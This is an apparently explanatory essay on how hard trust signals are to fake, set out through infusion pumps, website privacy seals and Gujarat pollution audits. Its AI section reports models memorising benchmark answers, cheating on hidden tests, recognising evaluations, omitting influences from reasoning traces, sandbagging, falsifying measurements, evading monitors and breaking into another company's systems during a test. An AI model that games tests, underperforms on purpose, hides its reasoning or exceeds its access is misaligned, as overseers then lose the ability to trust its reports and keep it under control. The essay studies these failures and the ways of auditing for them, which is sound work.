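A proof covers only the statement proved. In the pump example, that statement is that the software never commands a rate above the limit. The hospital wants to know that patients will not get too much of a drug, which also depends on the motor, the sensors, the tubing and the nurse. A supplier could prove something easy, such as that the screen always displays a number, and advertise the pump as "mathematically verified". The proof would be valid, but a buyer who didn't read the statement would be misled.

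A receiver must also be able to tell a valid proof from an invalid one, and someone who cannot follow a 200-page argument cannot do so. Checking the proof by computer largely solves this, but the receiver must then trust the checking program and whoever translated the statement into its language. Decryption has similar limits, since someone who steals a key can read the message as easily as the key's owner.

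So the critic is right that some signals guarantee that some narrow statements are true. But trustworthiness is broader than any of these statements, and they support only to some degree the conclusion that someone will do what others rely on them to do.

An unfakeable signal may even convey nothing, although the economist Robert Frank's full disclosure principle seems to show that such signals force everyone to reveal the truth. Suppose five pump makers each sell a different grade of pump, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each can prove its true grade but not a false one. If buyers assume that a silent maker is average, at grade 3, the makers of grades 4 and 5 gain by publishing their proofs. The average among silent makers is then 2, so the maker of grade 3 publishes too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the maker of grade 2 also publishes. Only the maker of grade 1 stays silent, and buyers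 can infer its grade from its silence.

*Disclosure and Information Transfer in Signaling Games* shows that this argument does not always hold. Even when bluffing is impossible, a pooling equilibrium can exist, and so can one that involves deception. Pooling could last among the pump makers, for example, if none of them published a proof, because buyers would never learn to read one or to treat its absence as a bad sign. The first maker to publish would then gain nothing by it. A useful signal must therefore be hard to fake, and receivers must also respond to its presence and absence.

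### Why one scale cannot rank every signal

Even if fakeability is a matter of degree, trust signals have no single order from easiest to hardest to fake, because the order depends on who is faking. Bruner (2024), in *Assertions*, mentions a suburbanite who buys an $80,000 pickup truck to show that he is wealthy and uses it mostly to haul groceries. The truck is good evidence of wealth if people of modest means cannot get one, but not in a town where they can easily borrow one from a cousin who sells trucks.

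Which of two signals is harder to fake can depend on who is trying to fake them. Suppose a homeowner choosing a builder can ask for either a bank statement showing $50,000 or a staircase joint made on the spot. Of 100 untrustworthy builders in one town, 80 have the money but not the skill, and 20 have the skill but not the money, so asking for the joint would screen out more of them. In a town with the opposite mix, asking for the bank statement would screen out more.

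The receiver's checks matter as much as the faker's means. Bruner shows this with a model of an ordinary assertion. Alf knows whether the market is favourable. He wants his friend Betty to invest in his bakery either way, but she wants to invest only if it is. When he tells her that the market is favourable, she can believe him or investigate. A good outcome gives Betty a payoff of 1. Investigating reduces her payoff by $m$. If Alf has lied, she also punishes him, which damages his credibility and reduces her payoff by a further $c$.

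If the market is favourable with probability $q$, and investigation is neither too expensive nor free, the equilibrium is a mixture in which Alf sometimes lies and Betty sometimes checks. The chance that Alf believes what he says is then

$$\frac{(1-c)\,q}{(1-c)\,q+m}.$$

In Bruner's example, $q$ is 0.66, $m$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.4. Before Alf speaks, Betty puts the chance of a favourable market at 66%. His assurance raises it only to 66.4%, because he would lie in about 98% of unfavourable markets. If investigating cost her 0.02 instead, his assurance would raise it to about 95%. Alf's words, his motives and the truth about the market are the same in both cases. The formula doesn't include the severity of his punishment because Betty responds to a heavier penalty by checking less often, much as the target does in Fearon's model of mimicry.

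Some signals depend on the receiver less than others. A seabird called the fulmar may challenge a rival by moving in until they are breast to breast. Bruner points out that moving closer does the bird little harm in itself but leaves it exposed if the rival attacks, so the harm from bluffing depends on what the rival does. By contrast, if Alf's guilt about lying would outweigh what he would gain, he tells the truth whether or not Betty checks, and she can rely on his word if she knows this about him.

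Signals still form a continuum despite these cases, because the ratio $t/f$ ranks them all for a given group of senders and a given receiver. The ranking can change with a different group of senders or a receiver who checks less carefully. A regulator who copies a list of "strong signals" from another industry may therefore get a list of weak ones.

### Evidence from the inside is not always hard to fake

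Coming from the inside and being hard to fake are separate properties, and all four combinations occur in the example of the infusion pump.

| | Easy to fake | Hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| **From the inside** (how the pump decides) | The supplier's brochure explaining how the software calculates the rate | An independent engineer's reading of software copied from a pump that the hospital picked at random |
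| **From the outside** (what the pump does) | The score from the supplier's own simulations | The hospital's test with settings that it kept secret |

The brochure describes the pump's inner workings, but a supplier can claim that the software performs a careful calculation when it doesn't. The hospital's test doesn't directly show the calculation, but a pump that often exceeds the limit would almost certainly fail. In both rows, the evidence on the right is harder to fake because the supplier doesn't control what the hospital sees.

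It's easy to confuse how deep a view is with how hard it is to fake, because looking inside something often requires access that the sender would rather not give. An engineer with that access to a supplier's files can see things that are difficult to disguise. If the supplier instead chooses which files the engineer sees, the view is just as deep but much easier to fake.

A hospital should choose its own secret test over the brochure. Choosing between an engineer's reading of the software and the trials is harder, because each can reveal faults that the other misses. The engineer may notice an error that affects one infusion in 100,000, which 3,000 trials would probably not trigger. But nobody could discover by reading the software that a motor runs too fast, and the trials may reveal this.

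## Test scores, explanations and reasoning traces of AI systems

Anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system faces much the same choice as the hospital with its infusion pumps. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, test scores are extrinsic evidence and accurate explanations are intrinsic evidence. Many language models now also produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they work through a problem in writing before answering. Training can shape this trace like any other text the model generates, even though it looks like a direct view of the model's reasoning.

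### Answers learned in training

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard benchmark for programming, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on a reported issue that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the old code and has to write a fix. Tests that the model cannot see then check whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else.

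OpenAI built this set in 2024 by removing faulty problems from an older benchmark, but faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

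Such faults lower a model's score unless its training data included what the tests require. That may well be the case, because the original fixes are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three other models had memorized. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including exact line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also reproduced fixes they could only have seen in training.

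GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning trace, the model mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The score was the same as for an ordinary success, so only the trace showed where the answer had come from.

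Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). If the 82 faulty problems were unsolvable without inside knowledge and the other 418 were sound, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and any points above that would come from memory.

The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. OpenAI also competes with the companies whose models it tested, but its own model was among those that had memorised fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also rates the benchmark "Flawed".

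Testing a model on new problems reduces the chance that it has memorized the answers. When GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on a test of exploiting known security flaws, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. While taking the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized because nobody had published them. However, twenty problems is a small sample, and OpenAI both wrote and ran the test.

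### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer can also raise a published score by choosing which result to publish. For example, a developer might test ten versions of a model that would each solve 70% of some kind of task in the long run. On a test of 200 tasks, luck typically moves a score by about three percentage points, so the best of the ten will score about 75% on average if their errors are independent. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but the developer could do the same on other benchmarks.

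Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4. Buyers can allow for this if they know how many versions a developer tried, so it is worth asking for that number along with the score.

### Cheating during the test

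A model can also raise its score by cheating, without any help from its developer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

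The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to complete the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out attempts with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

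METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. An outside evaluator therefore had to rely partly on figures from the developer it was evaluating. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

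METR believes that how much a model cheats also depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a broader class of behaviour, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task while missing its point. It found that models did this slightly more often when they reasoned more, although the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

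METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating it saw was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

A clean test result is stronger evidence that a model is sound when faulty models rarely pass. Suppose half of all models had a serious hidden fault. If testing exposed 90% of the faulty ones, a model that passed would have about a 9% chance of being faulty. If testing exposed only 20% of them, that chance would be about 44%, only slightly lower than the 50% chance before testing.

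### Recognising a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to behave differently during emissions tests, but language models can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. The models read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

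If the ratings for test and real transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, a rough calculation shows that a model with an AUROC of 0.89 can classify about 81% of each kind correctly. In the worst case, a model would misbehave whenever it took a situation for real and never otherwise. It would then misbehave in about 19% of tests and 81% of real cases. With an AUROC of 0.76, the figures would be about 31% and 69%.

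Li and colleagues did not find that any model behaves like this. They measured whether models can spot a test when asked, and a model that can do so may never consider the question otherwise. They therefore treat their results as an upper limit, assuming that the models answer honestly. Their real-use transcripts came from public sources and may differ from what a developer's customers write. The ratings also depended on which model had produced a transcript. In one comparison, all the models rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most lifelike, whatever their source.

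Models often don't mention in writing that they may be in a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity. They measured the average difference in activity between paired prompts, using 16 pairs in which one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. This difference helped to separate ordinary chat requests from the questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognised it.

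The internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain such a remark. But when Heidari and colleagues strengthened the signal, several models made the remark more often, so the two are connected. The AUROC figures come from each model's best layer, which slightly overstates how well the method works, and at some layers it did worse than guessing. Even so, counting remarks probably understates how often models can tell.

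The count also depends on what qualifies as a remark, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Heidari and colleagues told the language model that graded the answers to choose the lower score when in doubt. But even a hedged comment such as "this might be a test" counts under the grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026).

Some of the clearest evidence on where this behaviour comes from concerns OpenAI's o3. It was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published figures on o3 in September 2025. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, trace those figures to a stage of training meant only to improve the model's abilities. In tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the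 share of reasoning traces in which the model identified the test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, even though the stage included no such tests. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

A similar change took place in OLMo 3, an open model. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions that differ only by about three weeks of reinforcement learning. The extra training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned being tested.

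Findings differ on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's remarks about tests affected how often it misbehaved. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which such remarks made open models look safer than they were. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In many of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor it but misbehaved about as often as before.

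Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what a model stands to gain. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told o3 that a high score would prevent its release, and in a variant they told it that a low score would. Its reasoning about the test increased during training only in the first version. A study may find little effect because it gives the model no reason to treat the test differently.

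Evaluators have started to account for the problem. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether one of Anthropic's models was misaligned, because its outputs so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

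### Explanations that look fair

Explanations seem to avoid these problems because they concern the reasoning as well as the result. LIME, a popular tool that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, explains a single prediction by changing the input many times and recording which changes affect the output. In one of their examples, a program that appeared to tell wolves from huskies was actually detecting snow in the background.

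In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could defeat LIME and a similar tool called SHAP. They built programs that used race to make predictions about real people, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The tools create artificial inputs that look different from real people's records, so the programs could detect these inputs and base their answers to them on something harmless. The tools then reported that race played little or no part. This was a demonstration, not a real fraud, but the programs worked like a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

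LIME infers a program's reasons from its answers, without looking inside the program. Its explanation is therefore the result of a small test, although LIME presents it as a view of the program's reasoning. A developer would find it much harder to hide a rule about race from an inspector who had the program's code.

An explanation can also raise trust without telling people anything. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) split 30 people into three groups and gave them recommendations from a prototype nutrition app with a real explanation, one that conveyed no information, or none. People reported about as much trust with the empty explanations as with the real ones. The groups were too small to measure the effect precisely.

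Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had participants classify reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right, so they did little to help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The joint performance of participants and the system was no better when the system explained its answers than when it gave only the answers.

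Visser and colleagues argue that most work on explanations tries to increase trust so that people don't ignore a system when it is right. Less of it addresses the opposite error, following a system when it is wrong. To avoid that second error, people need specific reasons to doubt an answer. Visser and colleagues therefore suggest measuring trust and distrust separately, since someone can be willing to use a system and still watch it closely. They also cite proposals to show users a system's past performance and examples of its failures.

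### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace is faithful if it states what led to the answer. Researchers cannot directly compare a trace with the model's true reasoning, so they introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces mention hints that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude's traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to a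 lack of space.

Given these figures, an auditor learns more from a trace that mentions a hint than from one that doesn't. Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, and the trace mentions it in 25% of those cases and in 1% of the cases where it had no influence. If the trace mentions the hint, the chance that the hint influenced the answer rises from 50% to 96%. If the trace doesn't mention it, the chance falls only to about 43%.

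How faithfully a model's reasoning trace reports what influenced its answer can also depend on where that influence appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* tested 15 models with cues about a preferred answer, placed either in the user's message or in the output of a tool the model was using. The models more often stated in their traces that they were following the cue when it came from the user than when it came from the tool.

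In the user condition, the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested (2.7% of the time, compared with 0.9%), which might have explained the gap between the conditions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) checked this by excluding the traces that mentioned a test. The gap remained, and in some models it widened, as in Kimi K2.6, where it rose from 0.215 to 0.241. A model that is open about its users' influence may therefore be less open about the influence of what it reads in a file or on a web page, where an outsider could have planted the cue.

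Experiments with hints also make traces look worse than they may be in practice. A model can adopt a hint without working anything out, so the hint need not appear in the trace. But if a model cannot solve a problem, such as a long calculation, without writing down intermediate steps, the trace must contain at least some of the reasoning it used.

### Why OpenAI keeps traces away from graders

Despite these omissions, traces have revealed problems that scores did not. They showed that GPT-5.2 had information about `edit_only` in advance and that o3 was reasoning about its graders. Traces are informative partly because models have had trouble controlling what they write in them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this limitation as reassuring for safety. Traces are worth reading as long as a model whose reasoning would reveal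 a problem cannot easily produce a harmless-looking trace instead.

Training could make reasoning traces less trustworthy. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores the model's work, and the model learns to do more of whatever scores well. If the grader also reads the trace, the model may learn to write traces that score well. A penalty for writing "I will fake this result" can teach the model to stop faking results or merely to leave out the sentence, because either change improves the score.

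OpenAI therefore tries to keep traces away from the graders that determine rewards. It still reads them, and its monitoring systems check the traces of models used inside the company. The restriction applies only to using traces as a training target. In June 2026, METR listed this practice as one reason to think OpenAI would notice serious misbehaviour. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it described preserving its ability to monitor traces as a core goal of its research.

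The practice of leaving reasoning traces ungraded has failed at least once. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally assessed traces during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, and it published evidence that the traces had remained useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The review is a useful outside check, although it drew on discussions with OpenAI's staff. A customer could not have discovered the mistake from the finished model's answers, so anyone relying on this practice is partly relying on the developer's word.

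Keeping graders away from traces also doesn't guarantee that the traces will stay informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its traces better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. The company found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that a model has to write down some of its work on harder tasks.

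OpenAI also reports that Astra misbehaves less than Sol, which should itself lead to fewer incriminating traces. OpenAI still treats the decline as a real loss of visibility and wants auditing methods that don't depend on traces. It has released many of its tests of how much traces reveal so that other developers can run them on their own models and publish the results.

### What a score can prove and a trace can explain

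Test scores are much better evidence of ability than of inability. If the problems are new, the grading is sound and the model has no way to cheat, a high score is close to an index, because a model that cannot solve hard problems cannot produce it. A low score is easy to fake, since any capable model can give wrong answers. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the released version of o3 had information that doing well would have consequences it might act to avoid, and it deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of attempts.

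Good behaviour in a test is also easier to fake than ability. A model that would cause harm in real use can behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, and the only skill this requires is recognising the test. A well-designed test can therefore give a company good evidence of whether a model can write secure software, but weaker evidence of whether the model would sabotage the software if it had an incentive to and detected no monitoring.

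A reasoning trace can show why a model produced a result. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the trace may show that it considered the harm, misunderstood the request, or expected a grader to penalise an answer. These reasons lead to different predictions about what the model will do when no grader is present, and the refusal alone doesn't distinguish them. A trace can distinguish them from a single case, while a test would need many carefully varied cases. But a trace cannot establish that the model's work is correct, because a sensible plan can still end in a wrong answer.

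Sometimes test scores and reasoning traces both improve, but the explanation remains uncertain. In another of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 has to record measurements that exceed a permitted limit and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. Between the end of its ability training and its release, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of its traces that contained reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may still reason about its graders without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are working on ways to distinguish these possibilities. They warn that training a model against a detector that reads its traces or internal activity may only make it better at avoiding detection.

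## Certificates and audits

A hospital that can't inspect an infusion pump can buy one that an outside body has certified. It then has to judge the certifier instead of the supplier, which is often easier because a certifier that vouches for thousands of products builds up a long record.

A certificate can still be unreliable. If the supplier chooses and pays the certifier, the certifier has a reason to be lenient. The certifier may also see too little of the product, or apply a standard that leaves out what buyers care about. It has little reason to be careful if nobody rechecks its work, or if it loses nothing when a certified product fails.

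Letting suppliers choose their certifier can make certificates much less reliable, even if no certifier changes its standards. Suppose again that 60% of suppliers are trustworthy and that 95% of those can get a certificate. Half of the certifiers are careful and pass 5% of untrustworthy applicants, the other half are lax and pass 90%, and buyers can't tell their certificates apart. If a regulator assigns applicants to certifiers at random, 47.5% of the untrustworthy ones pass, and a certified supplier has a 75% chance of being trustworthy. If applicants choose for themselves, the untrustworthy ones all go to lax certifiers, and that chance falls to 61%.

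### Website privacy seals

In the 2000s, websites could buy a seal from a private certifier to show visitors that they handled personal data responsibly. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe, and a smaller competitor was BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million popular websites.

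To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites and tested them. They entered a new email address in each form and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.)

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
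|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so $t/f$ was about 0.45. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have cut their odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half.

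Edelman found that TRUSTe's seal was associated with lower trustworthiness even among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. He limited the comparison to these sites because complicated sites might both seek seals more often and have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

### Why dubious sites wanted the seal

Edelman explains the result by adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the people it is least meant for. Car insurers face it when bad drivers are the keenest to buy generous cover. In an invented example, a seal costs $8,000 a year. A well-known honest shop gains only $5,000 from it, because customers already trust the shop. A site that sells its visitors' email addresses gains $20,000, because many visitors would otherwise hesitate to sign up, so only this site buys the seal.

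In Spence's model, schooling worked as a signal because it was harder for less productive workers to get. Strict inspections could have made TRUSTe's seal similarly hard for dubious sites to get. But TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and it earned a fee only when it certified a site.

TRUSTe's standard also left out much of what visitors cared about. Some of its rules repeated what sites already had to do, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails, which federal law required. No rule limited how many emails a site could send. Edelman found that giving an address to Maxmoolah.com, a certified site that promised free gifts, led to 485 emails a week. A site could follow all of TRUSTe's rules and still mislead visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty.

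TRUSTe rarely acted on complaints. It revoked only two certificates in ten years and concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything. In 2004, it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later discovered that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy. TRUSTe had little to lose from such mistakes, since it told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

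TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to get a certificate and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy, along with 5.4% of the accepted ones, then about 17% of applicants were untrustworthy. TRUSTe could have rejected seven in ten of the untrustworthy applicants and still certified a group of sites that was less trustworthy than average.

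Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal lasted because visitors were slow to learn that it was useless. Once they learned to ignore it, sites should stop paying for it. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour because he had no records from the time. The first members gave the seal a good reputation, and later ones could benefit from it, much as impostors benefited from Twitter's checkmark.

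BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its certified sites did better, but with only three bad sites among 287, we can't be sure that the seal was a useful sign of trustworthiness. None of Edelman's regression estimates for it is statistically significant, and the one for sites with downloads or sign-up forms is negative. Careful review was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals when it closed the scheme to new applicants.

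### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to measure its emissions three times a year and report them to the state regulator. Factories usually paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the work at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

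Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform in cooperation with the regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 of them for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
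3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with independent measurements.

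| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, for all pollutants, that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors reported as just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, most reported levels of particulate matter (small particles in smoke) were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Such readings showed compliance without attracting attention. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were above the limit.

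The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came mostly from better incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and only the fall in water pollution was statistically significant. This estimate also depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants without the reform, and it shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

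Plants slightly above the limit did not clean up because the regulator was unlikely to penalise them heavily. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest audit changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on it.

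Because the researchers introduced the rules together, they could not measure each one's separate effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules support each other. Auditors could collect the higher fee and still accept bribes if there were no rechecks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors were not randomly assigned.

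Better audits need not be prohibitively expensive. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the cost of reducing pollution, and tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They warn that auditors and engineers might start to collude over a longer period.

### What an auditor of an AI company can see

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement among large technology companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what they could access and whom they would report to.

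Evaluators want to work inside AI companies because testing only the finished model is too late for some risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this behaviour, which arose much earlier in development. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, for example whether it monitors every use of a model.

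Apollo Research wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but academic researchers had already made a similar case. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send a model questions and read its answers. Access to the model's internal workings lets them test it more thoroughly, and access to training data and company records lets them examine how the developer built it.

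Anthropic gave a team from METR access to its systems in October. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and Apollo Research's come from its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

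| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it |
| Access to information | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Access to employees | Employees can share what they would tell a colleague working on the same risks, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Only employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo Research can suggest others |

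OpenAI's terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

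Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

Access to employees matters because they can tell an auditor what to look for. Weeks before OpenAI announced its assessors, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, assessors may learn little even from the employees they are allowed to meet.

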